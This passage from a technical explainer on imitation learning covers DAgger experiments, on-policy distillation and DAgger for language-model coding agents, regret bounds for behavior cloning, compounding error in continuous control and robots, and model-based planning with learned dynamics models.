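The second game was Super Mario Bros., with a planning program as the expert. The planner could read the game's internal state and simulate the future exactly, while the learner saw only features of the last few screen images. The cloned player often got stuck against an obstacle. The planner always jumped over obstacles from some distance away, so its data contained no examples of escaping from right beside one. DAgger's player also got stuck in early rounds, but the planner labeled those situations, and the player learned to jump out.

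After twenty rounds of 5,000 new data points each, DAgger's player covered 2,980 units of distance per stage without mixing and 3,030 when β_i halved each round. A full stage is 4,200 to 4,300 units long. Ross and colleagues suggest that a little help from the expert got Mario unstuck sooner and so produced more varied data. When β_i fell by only a tenth each round, learning was much slower and the player was still improving at the end. DAgger beat SMILe and an older method called SEARN. Its player still stopped well short of the end of the average stage, perhaps partly because the planner had much more information than the learner, which would be a case of a large ε_N.

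DAgger produced a smaller gain in handwriting recognition. Training the program with its own guess at the previous letter as input, instead of the correct letter, raised its accuracy from 83.6% to 85.5%. Reading each letter on its own gave 82%. DAgger needed no new expert labels because the dataset already contained the correct answer for every letter, whatever the program had guessed before.

### Language models as students

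A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and everything it has written so far becomes part of its next input. Developers often train a small *student* model on text written by a larger *teacher*, which is behavior cloning. In *on-policy distillation*, the student writes the text and the teacher gives its probabilities for the next token at each point. *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (Song and Zheng, 2026) traces the idea back to DAgger. If the student makes a wrong step halfway through a mathematical solution, the teacher's original solution no longer shows how to continue, but the teacher can still give probabilities for the next token from that point.

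The student uses this advice differently from a DAgger learner. Training reduces the divergence between the two models' probabilities, which can be measured in either direction. *DASH-OPD* (2026) explains that the forward divergence pushes the student to cover everything the teacher might do, while the reverse divergence lets it concentrate on a few things to which the teacher gives high probability. Unlike DAgger, which supplies the expert's choice, a common version of the reverse method scores only the token that the student wrote. If the teacher gives that token a low probability, the student learns to avoid it but gets little direct help towards a better one, especially if it almost never writes the better one.

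The teacher's advice can also be poor. A theorem about imitation can define the expert's action as correct, but a teacher model is itself a learned policy, and a student's muddled partial solution may be unlike anything in the teacher's training data. Song and Zheng warn that a capable teacher can be misleading after a student's mistake, and *Teacher Should Think Ahead* (2026) likewise describes next-token advice as unreliable in some states that students reach.

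The shift is easiest to see in *agents*, language models that work through a task over many turns by running commands and reading the results. In *Imitation Learning for Multi-turn LM Agents via On-policy Expert Corrections*, Lauffer, Deng and colleagues (2025) studied student models that had learned to fix software bugs by imitating Claude 3.7 Sonnet. They ran the students and Sonnet repeatedly on ten problems, converted the history at each turn into a vector, and measured how far apart the two sets of vectors were. The distance dipped until about turn 10, rose sharply until turn 30, and then rose more slowly.

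To correct this, Lauffer and colleagues let the student start a task, switched to the expert at a random turn, and kept the attempts whose final code passed the tests. They evaluated the trained students on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real bugs from public software projects. A student trained on 3,000 complete expert attempts solved 36.0% of the bugs, while one trained on 2,000 complete attempts and 961 mixed ones solved 40.0%.

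The mixed attempts helped only when the student trained on the expert's turns alone. When it also learned to copy its own turns from the same attempts, it scored 31.8%, about the same as its 31.2% before this training. The student's states were useful because they were paired with the expert's actions. Lauffer and colleagues note that DAgger's guarantee does not apply to their method, since the states are only partly the student's own.

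Li, Qiang and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents*, stayed closer to the original loop. Their students were two Qwen3 models with about 4 billion and 8 billion parameters, and the teacher was a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 coding model. At each turn, the teacher acted with probability β_i and the student acted otherwise, and the teacher supplied a label in either case. They compared this with supervised training on the teacher's successful attempts, on-policy distillation, and GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that rewards the student when its code passes the tests. They also tried a version in which the student starts and the teacher finishes. The shares of SWE-bench Verified tasks solved were:

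| Training method | 4B student | 8B student |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original model | 11.2% | 7.7% |
| GRPO | 11.6% | 8.2% |
| Cloning the teacher's successful attempts | 22.9% | 23.4% |
| On-policy distillation | 23.4% | 26.2% |
| Student starts, teacher finishes | 24.5% | 27.3% |
| DAgger with turn-by-turn mixing | 27.3% | 29.8% |

DAgger beat on-policy distillation, the best of the other established methods, by 3.9 points for the smaller student and 3.6 for the larger one.

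SWE-bench Verified scores no longer mean much on their own. OpenAI audited the benchmark in February 2026 and found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training. It also checked 138 problems that models often failed, and found that at least 59.4% of them had tests that reject correct solutions. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks benchmarks, also rates the benchmark as flawed. The scores are useful here only for comparing students trained and tested in the same set-up, not for comparing them with other teams' published results.

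Even within the shared set-up, DAgger led on-policy distillation by only 18 tasks for one student and 17 for the other, out of the 466 that Li and colleagues could run. DAgger also led on 100 held-out tasks from the training collection, by one task for one student and three for the other. GRPO trained on far fewer tasks than the other methods, so its low scores don't show that reinforcement learning is worse.

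Li and colleagues tested this more directly by measuring the smaller student's divergence from the teacher on the student's own states, which plays the role of ε in the theorem. Under cloning, the divergence fell from about 0.27 to 0.10, then rose to 0.126 as training continued on more of the teacher's data. Under DAgger, it fell to about 0.10 and stayed there. As with the kart, extra demonstrations from the expert's own states stopped helping, and the cloned student's score on a sample of 100 SWE-bench tasks peaked at 20% before slipping to 19%. The DAgger student reached 26% with the same amount of data.

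On-policy distillation instead did poorly early on, solving 13% of those tasks with about 3,000 training samples, compared with 20% for DAgger. Li and colleagues attribute this to weak students getting stuck early, so that the teacher labels attempts that are making no progress. Mixing in the teacher's turns keeps the attempts productive.

Their version departs from the 2011 algorithm in two ways that matter for the theory. First, the mixing rate β_i started at 1 and never fell below 0.6, so even in the last round the student took five turns in a row only about 1% of the time. This violates the requirement that the average β_i approach zero. Second, each round trained only on its new batch of attempts, so the method isn't follow-the-leader and the no-regret argument doesn't apply. The results are therefore experimental evidence without the 2011 algorithm's theoretical support.

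### What the labels cost

Cloning needs an expert only during the demonstrations, whereas DAgger needs one in every round. Twenty laps in the kart game took about 20,000 labels. Li and colleagues ran 512 tasks in each of five rounds, with up to 100 turns per task, and the teacher had to answer at every turn. A language model can provide these answers, though using it costs money. DAgger needs only the answers, so the teacher can be a commercial model whose probabilities aren't available.

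Labelling is harder for a person. A human driver labelling the network's drive has to turn a wheel that doesn't control the car. Liu and colleagues point out that the driver then loses the feedback people rely on to steer, so the labels are likely to be worse.

The learner also has to actually make its mistakes during training. A fall in the kart game or a failed bug fix in an isolated copy of the software harms nobody, but a car that leaves the road may hurt someone. Several later methods therefore let the expert take control. In some, a person watches and decides when to step in, which Liu and colleagues consider unreliable because people are inconsistent. In others, the learner asks for help when a state looks unfamiliar or risky.

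Their own method, AdapMen, hands control to the expert only when the learner's action would cost more than a threshold p, and trains on the states where this happens. If δ is the share of states in which the expert steps in, and ε is the error on those states after training, they prove that

J(π*) − J(π̂) ≤ pT + δεT²

With a threshold of zero, the expert controls the whole drive and the bound is the same as for cloning. A higher threshold allows small mistakes, which adds pT to the bound but reduces δ. For the one-minute drive with ε = 1/10,000, if a threshold of 0.01 lowered δ to 5%, the bound would fall from 144 steps to about 19. If most of the learner's mistakes are serious, though, a higher threshold barely lowers δ, and the expert still does much of the driving.

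## When cloning is as good as interaction, and when it is far worse

DAgger needs an expert who can answer questions in every round, so it matters when recordings alone would do as well. In *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, Foster, Block and Misra (2024) found that cloning can achieve the linear growth in loss with T that researchers had credited to DAgger, even in tasks where the expert can't recover from a mistake. They measured error over whole episodes. The T²ε bound, which suggests that recordings alone would rarely do as well, starts from the share of steps on which the learner disagrees with the expert, and the same share can lead to very different losses.

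Here π* is again the expert and π̂ the learner, n is the number of recorded expert episodes, and R is the maximum total reward in an episode. R equals T if the driver can earn up to 1 at every step, but it equals 1 if the only reward is 1 for arriving, however long the drive takes.

### Counting bad episodes instead of bad steps

In the fork example, the learner's error is only ε when averaged over steps, but it takes the wrong branch in a share Tε of its episodes. Call the share of episodes with at least one disagreement ρ. The learner can lose at most R in such an episode and loses nothing in the others, so

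J(π*) − J(π̂) ≤ Rρ

For the fork, this gives T × Tε = T²ε, as before. One factor of T comes from spreading a single mistake over the whole drive.

The next step is to find how fast ρ falls as the recordings accumulate. Suppose the expert always takes the same action in the same state, and the learner chooses from a class Π of |Π| deterministic policies, one of which is the expert's. It picks any policy that matches every recorded action. A policy that disagrees with the expert in a share ρ of episodes would match all n recordings with probability (1 − ρ)^n, which is at most e^(−ρn). By the union bound, the chance that any policy this bad survives is at most |Π|e^(−ρn). Setting that chance to δ and solving for ρ shows that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

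ρ ≤ log(|Π|/δ)/n

The bound on ρ doesn't depend on the horizon. With a million candidate policies, a thousand recorded one-minute drives and δ = 5%, ρ is at most 1.7%, so the regret is at most 20 of the 1,200 steps. The older method would use 1.7% as a limit on ε and multiply it by T², giving a bound of about 24,000 steps, which guarantees nothing because a drive has only 1,200.

Foster and colleagues point out that each half of the older argument is tight, but in different tasks. The error per step can be as large as log|Π|/n in one task, and regret can be T² times the error per step in another. Suppose one drive in a thousand takes place in snow, the recordings contain no snow, and the learner steers wrongly in snow from start to finish. Then the error per step is as large as the share of bad episodes, but each wrong action accounts for only one lost step. At the fork, a single wrong action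 ruins 1,200 steps but adds very little to the error per step.

Being able to question the expert at every step doesn't help a learner with situations that never come up in training. Foster and colleagues prove that interaction doesn't always improve the regret rate. For any n and T, they construct a task with two states, two actions and two candidate policies in which every learner, interactive or not, has an expected regret of at least a constant times T/n. A wrong action in this task reduces the total reward by only 1, so recovery is as easy as DAgger's theory requires.

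### How log loss controls the whole episode

Matching every recorded action is hard for a neural network. Foster and colleagues show that if the learner misses even a small share of them, the regret can again be RT times that share. They therefore study *log loss*, which adds up log(1/p) over the recorded actions, where p is the probability the policy gave to the expert's action. A probability of 0.9 adds about 0.1 to the loss, and a probability of 0.01 adds about 4.6. Developers train language models on text with the same loss.

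Minimizing log loss selects the policy that makes the recorded episodes most likely. The probability of an episode is the product of the policy's probabilities for the actions and the environment's probabilities for the next states. The environment's part is the same for every policy, so we can compare policies without knowing it. Minimizing log loss therefore estimates the distribution of whole episodes, even though the loss is computed one action at a time.

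The *squared Hellinger distance* measures how good this estimate is. If P and Q give probabilities to episodes, then

D²(P, Q) = sum over all episodes of (√P − √Q)²

It is 0 when the two distributions are identical and 2 when they have no episodes in common. Standard results on maximum likelihood show that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the squared distance between the expert's episodes and the learner's is at most 2 log(|Π|/δ)/n. For a deterministic expert, Foster and colleagues prove that

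J(π*) − J(π̂) ≤ 4R × D²

and so the regret is at most 8R × log(2|Π|/δ)/n. For the thousand drives above, that is 168 steps instead of 20. The constant is larger, but a small failure to minimize the log loss now adds only a small multiple of R, with no factor of T.

The proof of the 4R bound starts from the inequality J(π*) − J(π̂) ≤ Rρ, where ρ is the probability of a disagreement when the expert acts and the learner only states what it would do. To connect this with the learner's own episodes, we need the probability of a disagreement with the roles reversed.

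The two chances are equal. Take any sequence of states s_1, s_2, …, s_T and let a*_t be the expert's action in s_t. The probability of passing through these states without a disagreement is

p(s_1) × π̂(a*_1 | s_1) × p(s_2 | s_1, a*_1) × π̂(a*_2 | s_2) × …

where p gives the environment's probabilities. If the expert drives, the π̂ terms are the chances that the learner would have agreed. If the learner drives, they are the chances that it actually takes the expert's actions. Either way the product is the same, and so is its sum over all sequences.

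This exchange introduced a factor of T in the older proof, because that proof had to bound how far the learner's states drift from the expert's. Here the exchange adds nothing to the bound, because an episode without a disagreement visits the expert's states whichever policy chooses the actions, and the bound already assigns the maximum loss to any episode with a disagreement.

It remains to compare the chance of disagreement with the Hellinger distance. Sort episodes into those that follow the expert's policy throughout and those that don't. All of the expert's episodes belong to the first group, but only a share 1 − ρ of the learner's do. Merging outcomes into groups can't increase the distance, so

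D² ≥ (1 − √(1−ρ))² + (√ρ)² = 2 − 2√(1−ρ) ≥ ρ

which is comfortably within the factor of 4 that Foster and colleagues allow. The square matters. Total variation distance would also bound the regret, and far more simply, but an estimate's error in total variation usually falls only as 1/√n, while its squared Hellinger distance falls as 1/n.

### Shared parameters

The guarantee depends on realizability, the assumption that Π contains the expert's policy. It also depends on the size of log|Π|, which can hide a factor of T. If one network with one set of parameters acts at every step, log|Π| need not grow with the length of the episode. If the learner fits a separate policy for each step, the number of possible combinations multiplies with each step, and its logarithm is T times as large. Writing c for log|Π| when the steps share parameters, and c₁ for the logarithm of the number of candidates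 at a single step when they don't, the regret of log-loss cloning is at most a constant times:

| Reward | Shared parameters | Separate policy for each step |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse: total of at most R, whatever T is | Rc/n | TRc₁/n |
| Dense: up to 1 at every step, so R = T | Tc/n | T²c₁/n |

The bottom right entry matches the rate |S|T²/n, which Rajaraman and colleagues proved optimal for tasks with |S| states. In their setting the expert may follow a different rule at every step, so a demonstration of what to do in a state at step 3 doesn't help in the same state at step 4. If the expert follows one rule throughout, the growth in the table is linear. A driver's response to a bend doesn't usually depend on how many seconds have passed since the start, so the shared column describes most driving better.

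Foster and colleagues also analyzed a version of DAgger that uses log loss. When each step has its own policy, DAgger's bound has the recoverability u in place of the R in cloning's bound, so for dense rewards the regret grows as uT instead of T². When the steps share parameters, DAgger's bound is uTc/n, which is no better than cloning's Tc/n unless u is well below 1. Foster and colleagues consider the shared-parameter comparison more relevant because almost all applied work shares parameters.

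The lower bound behind this conclusion only rules out an interactive method that improves on cloning for every policy class, so interaction can still help a great deal in a particular task. Foster and colleagues construct a two-step task (T = 2) in which the expert's behavior at the first step is random and very complicated, but correcting a bad first step is simple. Cloning has to learn the complicated behavior from recordings, while DAgger can ignore it and learn the correction, so the number of episodes DAgger needs doesn't grow with the complexity of the first step. With only two steps, this advantage doesn't come from a long horizon.

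### Experts who vary their actions

The symmetry argument fails if the expert chooses at random. Two independent runs of the same random policy will disagree, so a disagreement no longer means the learner made a mistake.

Foster and colleagues handle this case with a variance, σ². At each step, they compare the return the expert can expect before choosing an action with the return it can expect after choosing, square the difference, take the average, and add up the results over the episode. Ignoring constants and logarithms of n, R and δ, the regret is at most

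√(σ² × log|Π|/n) + R × log|Π|/n

For a deterministic expert, σ² is zero, which leaves the earlier rate. In general, σ² can be as large as R². With dense rewards, the regret can then be as large as T√(log|Π|/n), so doubling the length of a drive means four times as many recordings are needed to keep the regret below the same number of steps, compared with twice as many for a deterministic expert.

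The square root comes from the difficulty of estimating frequencies. It takes on the order of 10,000 observations to tell an expert who turns left 50% of the time from one who turns left 51% of the time, and if the two turns lead to different returns, a learner that gets the frequency wrong can earn a lower return than the expert. Foster and colleagues prove that interaction doesn't remove this shortfall either. The shortfall is smaller when any one action changes the expected return by at most a fixed amount, up or down. In that case σ² grows only in proportion to T, and twice as many recordings are again enough for a drive twice as long.

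For tasks with finitely many states, Rajaraman and colleagues found a faster rate that holds on average over possible sets of recordings. A learner that copies the observed frequency of each action in each state has an expected regret of at most about |S|T² log(n)/n, even if the expert acts at random. This bound falls almost as fast as 1/n and doesn't depend on the number of actions. Foster and colleagues explain that the rate holds only on average because the copied frequencies are as likely to err in the learner's favor as against it. In their hardest examples, the learner has at least a one in eight chance of a loss on the order of 1/√n. They expect the faster average rate to hold only for small tasks.

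### Walkers, video games and brackets

To test the theory, Foster and colleagues cloned neural network experts into networks with the same architecture but fresh random weights, so the learner could represent the expert. The tasks included Walker2d, in which a simulated two-legged figure learns to walk by controlling its joints, and BeamRider, an Atari game in which the policy sees the screen and chooses among nine actions. The experts were deterministic because they always played their average or most likely action. The researchers varied episode length from 50 to 500 steps and rescaled the rewards so that the expert's total was about 1 at every length.

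When the number of recorded episodes was held fixed, regret in Walker2d hardly changed with episode length. In BeamRider it fell somewhat as episodes grew longer, probably because a longer recording contains more examples. Because of the rescaling, these results correspond to the sparse row of the table. Regret that stays flat on this scale would grow linearly with episode length if it were counted in steps lost.

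Regret did rise with length in a language task, where a small transformer learned to complete strings of three kinds of brackets and earned a reward of 1 if every bracket closed in the right order. Regret also rose slightly with length in a simple driving game in which a car changes lanes to avoid obstacles. Foster and colleagues attribute both increases to the expert's policy becoming more complicated as the task gets longer, which makes log|Π| larger. As a rough check, they multiplied together the sizes of the expert network's weight matrices. This product grew a lot with length for the brackets and only a little for the car, which fits their explanation. However, the product is an indirect measure, and they used it to explain a result they already had.

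They also followed a Walker2d learner through one training run. With log loss, the error on held-out recordings tracked the reward the policy earned when it acted. With squared error, some policies had nearly the same held-out error but quite different rewards, though their Hellinger distance from the expert still predicted the reward well. So held-out error can indicate a policy's performance when the loss is suited to whole episodes and the learner can represent the expert.

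### When the learner can't represent the expert

The linear controller in the kart game couldn't represent its human expert's policy. Spencer and colleagues sort imitation problems by whether the learner can represent the expert's policy and, if it can't, by whether the expert's recordings cover the states the learner will reach.

In the regime Spencer and colleagues call *easy*, the learner can represent the expert, and the remedy is more data and a flexible enough model. They found that the usual benchmarks fall in this regime. With 25 expert episodes, plain cloning scored 5,349 on Walker2d against the expert's 5,496, and both scored the maximum of 500 on CartPole, a pole-balancing task. The largest gap was on Ant, a four-legged walker, at 3,353 against 4,186, but scores there varied widely between runs. Some earlier papers had reported that cloning did badly on benchmarks like these, but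 when Spencer and colleagues repeated the experiments with better optimization and different models, it did reasonably well. Walker2d is therefore a fair test of Foster and colleagues' theorem, but their experiments on it are a weak guide to how often real tasks meet the theorem's conditions.

In the *hard* regime, the learner can't represent the expert, and the expert never visits some states the learner will reach. Spencer and colleagues conclude that regret on the order of T²ε is then unavoidable without further help from the expert.

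They call the regime between these *Goldilocks*. The learner still can't represent the expert, but the expert visits every relevant state at least occasionally, so no state is more than C times as common under the learner as under the expert. The regret of cloning is then at most the smaller of TCuε and T²ε. The first is smaller only if Cu is less than T. In the earlier example, the network was near the edge of the road 400 times as often as the good driver. With C = 400 and u = 29, Cu is 11,600, so the old bound of 144 steps still applies. If C were 5, the bound would fall to about 17 steps.

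Spencer and colleagues propose ALICE, a family of algorithms for this regime that uses a simulator instead of further expert labels. The simplest version runs the learner in the simulator to determine which states it visits, then gives more weight to expert examples from states that the learner visits more often than the expert does. It retrains on the weighted examples and repeats the process. Its regret is at most uT(ε + γ), where γ is the error in estimating the weights.

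In this bound, ε is the error on the weighted examples, so a model too simple to steer well near the edge will still have a large ε. The bound also requires the expert to have visited the edge at least sometimes. Spencer and colleagues believe that many real problems meet this requirement but offer no experiment to show it. Cloning already did so well on their benchmarks that they couldn't use them to show that ALICE improves on cloning.

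### Causal confusion

Their reply to the causal account of imitation failures depends on the same distinctions. De Haan and colleagues observed in 2019 that giving a learner more information, such as its own past actions, could make it perform worse. They attributed this to *causal misidentification*, in which the learner relies on something that correlates with the expert's action but doesn't cause it, and they proposed methods from causal inference to correct it.

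The braking network described earlier learned to repeat its last action, a rule that fails only when the driver responds to a change, such as a traffic light turning green. Spencer and colleagues agree that the rule is harmful but argue that cloning need not learn it. If the recordings include every combination of light and previous action, and the model can represent how the driver uses them, cloning will learn to respond to the light given enough data. A network that follows the bad rule has had too little data or is too simple. Its average error is small but concentrated in a few states, and feedback from its own actions keeps the network in those states.

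This argument requires the learner to observe everything relevant that the expert used. Spencer and colleagues accept de Haan and colleagues' argument that cloning can fail even with unlimited data if a hidden factor influences both what the learner sees and what the expert does. They also note that de Haan and colleagues' remedy, much like DAgger, needs the expert to intervene during training.

### Small errors that grow exponentially

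All these results measure error by whether the learner takes the expert's action. A learner that chooses a steering angle almost never matches the expert exactly, so counting disagreements is useless. Developers often use regression instead, minimizing the average distance between the learner's action and the expert's. Simchowitz and colleagues (2025) proved that regret can then grow much faster than quadratically with the length of the task. *Understanding Behavior Cloning with Action Quantization* (Cao and Xie, 2026) describes the result as showing that regression with certain simple policy classes can lead to exponential growth.

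A one-line model of a car shows how a small error can grow this fast. Let x be the car's distance from the center of the lane in meters. The shape of the road halves this distance at every step, and steering moves the car by u meters:

next x = x/2 + u

The expert starts in the center and never needs to steer, so its recordings contain only x = 0 and u = 0. The learner's rule is u = 0.6x + 0.001, so its error on those recordings is always one millimeter. When the learner drives, the next x is 1.1x + 0.001, so any displacement grows by 10% at every step. The car is about 10 centimeters off after 25 steps, 1.2 meters off after 50 and nearly 13 meters off after 75. Since the regret can't exceed T, the exponential growth mainly affects how accurate the learner must be. Every 25 extra steps requires a training error about eleven times smaller.

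The road in this example dampens steering errors. If the learner's steering were wrong by a constant millimeter regardless of the car's position, the car would never be more than two millimeters off. Cao and Xie formalize this property as *incremental stability*, which requires that when two copies of the system run with the same random disturbances but slightly different actions, the effect of each difference in action fades by a constant factor per step. But stability alone doesn't keep the car close to its path, because the learner can react to its own displacement by steering further away.

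They therefore add a smoothness condition, *total variation continuity*, which requires the learner to have a high probability of taking exactly the same action in two nearby states. Ordinary smoothness, in which nearby states lead to nearby actions, is not enough, because the rule u = 0.6x + 0.001 satisfies it. A deterministic policy can satisfy total variation continuity only by keeping its action constant over small regions. A random policy can satisfy it by spreading its choices widely enough that its action distributions in the two states overlap, though this also raises its regression error.

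Under both conditions, Cao and Xie prove that the regret of regression is at most a constant times T × (the sum over steps of the average distance between the learner's action and the expert's, in the expert's states). They call this linear compounding. Since the sum has T terms, a fixed error per step still gives a bound that grows as T², though this is far slower than exponential growth.

Their main subject is a different way of handling continuous actions. Many recent robot models divide the range of each action into a finite number of values, or tokens, so that a transformer can predict movements as it predicts words. Log loss then works again, at the price of a rounding error. If the average rounding error is ε_q, the environment is stable and the policies are smooth in the sense above, the regret for a random expert is at most a constant times

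T × √(log(|Π|/δ)/n) + T² × ε_q

The first term has the same rate that Foster and colleagues found and shrinks with more recordings. The second term does not shrink, because more recordings can't recover the information that rounding removed.

Cao and Xie reduce the second term to linear growth in two special cases. In the first, the expert is deterministic, its actions change slowly with the state, and the bins are evenly spaced, so a small displacement rarely leads to a very different token. In the second, the learner plans the whole episode inside a model of the environment, also learned from the recordings, and then carries out the planned actions without looking at the real state again. It therefore can't react badly to displacement, but the method depends entirely on a stable environment. They also prove that no method in a broad class can do better than linear growth in ε_q.

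How a developer chooses the tokens also matters. Many systems learn them from data instead of using even bins, which can give a small average rounding error on the expert's actions. Cao and Xie construct a stable task with a smooth expert in which learned tokens have this small average error, yet the policy loses a constant share of the total reward even with unlimited data. The policy's own rounded actions take it into a region the expert rarely visits, where rounding changes the action sharply.

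### Robots that act without looking

Robot developers already let their policies act for short stretches without new observations. A policy takes in camera images, predicts, for example, the next 15 actions, and carries out several of them before taking in new images. Performance is typically best when it carries out an intermediate number of actions between observations. The common explanation is that making fewer decisions gives errors fewer chances to compound. In *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics*, Zeng, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) tested this explanation against another possibility, that people use memory when they demonstrate a task and most robot policies have almost none.

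A person may pause before inserting a part. A policy that sees only the last two camera frames can't tell whether the pause has just begun or is about to end, so it may keep pausing. If it carries out a longer series of predicted actions, the series can include the end of the pause. In the earlier theorems' terms, realizability fails because a policy with two frames of input can't represent an expert with a longer memory.

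Zeng and colleagues used a simulated task in which a robot picks up a table leg and screws it into a tabletop. They scripted one expert whose actions depended only on what the policy could also see, and a second version with hidden habits, such as waiting up to 16 steps before moving on or repeating an alignment a hidden number of times. Policies that copied the first expert succeeded most often when they took a new observation after every action, and success generally fell as they took more actions between observations. With the hidden habits added, an intermediate number of actions between observations worked best, as it did with human demonstrations. In three other simulated tasks, policies trained on human data also did best at an intermediate number, while those trained on an expert without memory did best at or near one action per observation.

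They then tried to reduce compounding error directly, still on the table task. If compounding error were the main reason to carry out several actions without looking, reducing it should favor looking more often. Policies trained on only 100 demonstrations from the memoryless expert did best when they carried out four actions at a time, so compounding error did matter when data were scarce. The best number of actions changed only slightly as the number of demonstrations rose from 200 to 1,000.

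The other attempt used a form of DAgger in which a person marks where a failed run began to go wrong and the expert demonstrates a correction from that point. Zeng and colleagues ran three rounds with 40 corrections each, starting from policies trained on 200 demonstrations. The best number of actions moved slightly toward one for policies that copied the memoryless expert and didn't change noticeably for the others. The corrections taught both kinds of policy to avoid missed insertions and similar slips. But a policy that repeatedly realigned the table leg continued to do so, because the corrections contained the same hidden habits as the original demonstrations.

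The study measures which execution length works best, but not how much compounding error reduces reward, and both attempts to reduce that error used a single task. Zhang and colleagues earlier found that acting without new observations still helped on another task, even with a memoryless expert and full information. Zeng and colleagues suspect that the difference arose from a small training set or from an expert that succeeded only about 70% of the time. Keeping only an expert's successes can make its behavior seem to depend on the past, even if none of its decisions did.

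Giving the policy a longer memory had a larger effect. Developers have often avoided long memories because of causal confusion, which Spencer and colleagues attribute to limited data or unsuitable models. With 200 human demonstrations of the table task, the best number of actions fell from six with two frames of memory to one or two with 16 or 20 frames. With 1,000 demonstrations from the scripted expert with hidden habits, the success rate was 93.2% for long-memory policies that looked often and 90.6% for the best two-frame policy. Zeng and colleagues saw the same shift on two real robot tasks, tipping a single pill out of a bottle and sliding a slip of paper into a small bag. In both, extending the memory from two frames to eight lowered the best number of actions from eight to two and raised the success rate, though each setting had only 20 trials.

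## Planning with a learned model of the environment

Recordings of an expert also show what each action did, so a developer can use them to fit a *dynamics model* instead of copying the actions. The model predicts the next state from the current state and action. A planner then searches for the policy with the highest return according to the model, and the robot carries out that policy in the real world. This is *model-based reinforcement learning*. As with a reward model, the developer optimizes a policy against something learned from limited data. As in imitation, errors can build up over an episode, because each predicted state becomes the input to the next prediction. Asadi, Kim and colleagues (2019) describe in *Combating the Compounding-Error Problem with a Multi-step Model* how small one-step errors can grow this way until long predictions are useless.

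Here π̂ is the policy the planner chooses, and π* is any policy we want to compare it with, such as the best one.

### A plan across a ledge

Suppose a delivery robot has 100 steps to cross a hillside and earns a reward of 1 for every step left after it arrives. Its logs contain thousands of trips along several paths, the quickest of which takes 60 steps, for a return of 40. A ledge would cut the trip to 40 steps, but it is too narrow, and the robot would fall. No logged trip used the ledge.

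A model fitted to these logs has zero error on them and on held-out trips along the same paths. But it also predicts that the robot can cross the ledge, perhaps because the ledge looks like other flat ground. The planner compares a return of 40 on the path with a predicted 60 on the ledge and picks the ledge every time. The true return on the ledge is 0, so the regret is 40.

If Ĵ is the return the model predicts, we can split the regret into three parts:

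J(π*) − J(π̂) = [J(π*) − Ĵ(π*)] + [Ĵ(π*) − Ĵ(π̂)] + [Ĵ(π̂) − J(π̂)]

The first bracket, how much the model undervalues the path, is 0. The second is 40 − 60 = −20, and it can't be positive if the planner finds the best policy in the model. The third, how much the model overvalues the chosen plan, is 60.

If the model had wrongly predicted that the ledge route took 80 steps, the planner would have ignored it and the error would have done no harm. The planner is therefore more likely to act on errors that make a plan look better than it is. Suppose the hillside has 20 impassable ledges, and the model has an independent 5% chance of mistaking each one for a shortcut. On average it is right about 95% of the ledges, but there is a 64% chance that it mistakes at least one for a shortcut, and the planner will then choose that route. Eysenbach, Khazatsky and colleagues (2021), in *Mismatched No More*,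 similarly warn that an agent may seek out the few states where an otherwise accurate model is wrong.

A cloned policy with zero error on the expert's states would stay on the paths, but the planner goes to the ledge even though the model has zero error on its training data.

### The guarantee for one round of data

*Agnostic System Identification for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2012) begins with a procedure called Batch. It collects exploration data, for example by watching an expert or trying random controls, then fits a model once and plans once.

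Let ε be the model's average error on the exploration data. For each state and action, the error is the sum of the absolute differences between the predicted and true probabilities of the next state, so it runs from 0 to 2. Let c(π) be the largest ratio between how often π meets any pair of state and action and how often the exploration data contain it. With rewards between 0 and 1,

J(π*) − J(π̂) ≤ planning error + ½ × (c(π̂) + c(π*)) × T² × ε

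The planning error is how much worse π̂ performs than π* inside the model. Ross and Bagnell use episodes without a fixed end and discount rewards by a factor of 1 − 1/T per step, so T is an effective horizon.

The T² comes from an argument much like the one for DAgger, in which the expert takes over one step later each time. Suppose the real world produces the first k steps of an episode and the model produces the rest. Raising k from 0 to T turns Ĵ(π) into J(π), replacing one predicted step with a real one each time. Each replacement changes the next state with probability equal to half the model's error at that step, and a different next state can change the return by at most T. Over T steps, the difference is at most ½T² times the model's average error on the states π visits in the real world. That error is at most c(π) × ε. Applying this to both π̂ and π* gives the bound.

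Ross and Bagnell consider the mismatch factor c(π*) unavoidable, because nobody can expect to match a policy that spends its time in states the data rarely cover. They call the other factor, c(π̂), the main drawback of Batch. The developer doesn't know π̂ when collecting the data, and if the model underestimates the cost of a rarely explored region, the planner will choose a policy that goes there. In the ledge example c(π̂) is infinite, so even zero training error does not guarantee good performance.

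The safest choice for Batch is often to explore every state and action equally. With 1,000 states and four actions, that limits both factors to 4,000, which is still a very large multiplier for an error. Exploring this way also usually requires a simulator that can start from any state.

### Running the plan and refitting the model

Ross and Bagnell's second algorithm extends DAgger, with the real world supplying the correct next state in place of an expert supplying the correct action. Each round has three steps:

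1. Collect new data, half from the exploration distribution and half from running the current policy.
2. Refit the model to the data from all rounds, or update it with another no-regret method.
3. Plan in the new model to get the next policy.

On the hillside, the first plan sends the robot over the ledge, and it falls. The new model is trained on data that includes the fall, so it predicts the fall and the next plan uses the path. If the model also misjudges other ledges, the robot may have to fall once at each.

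As for DAgger, let ε_N be the lowest average error of any single model on the combined data, and γ_N the average online regret. The best policy from the N rounds satisfies

J(π*) − J(π̂) ≤ average planning error + c(π*) × T² × (ε_N + γ_N)

The bound no longer contains the factor c(π̂). To see why, suppose that in some round the model's error is a on the current policy's own steps and b on the exploration data, so that its error on that round's data is (a + b)/2. By the earlier argument, the regret, apart from planning error, is at most ½T²(a + c(π*)b). Since c(π*) is at least 1, this is at most c(π*)T²(a + b)/2.

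Each half of the data corrects a different kind of mistake. If the model overrates a route, the planner will try it and the new data will show the error. If the model underrates a good route, the planner will avoid it, and only the exploration data can show that the route is good. Abbeel and Ng used a similar loop in 2005 but collected expert data only in the first round. After 50 equal rounds, those data would make up 2% of the total. A model with an average error of 1% could then have an error of 50% on the expert's route, compared with at most 2% under an even split. Ross and Bagnell call the even balance crucial when no model in the class is exact, because the model might otherwise fit the exploration data poorly to reduce error elsewhere.

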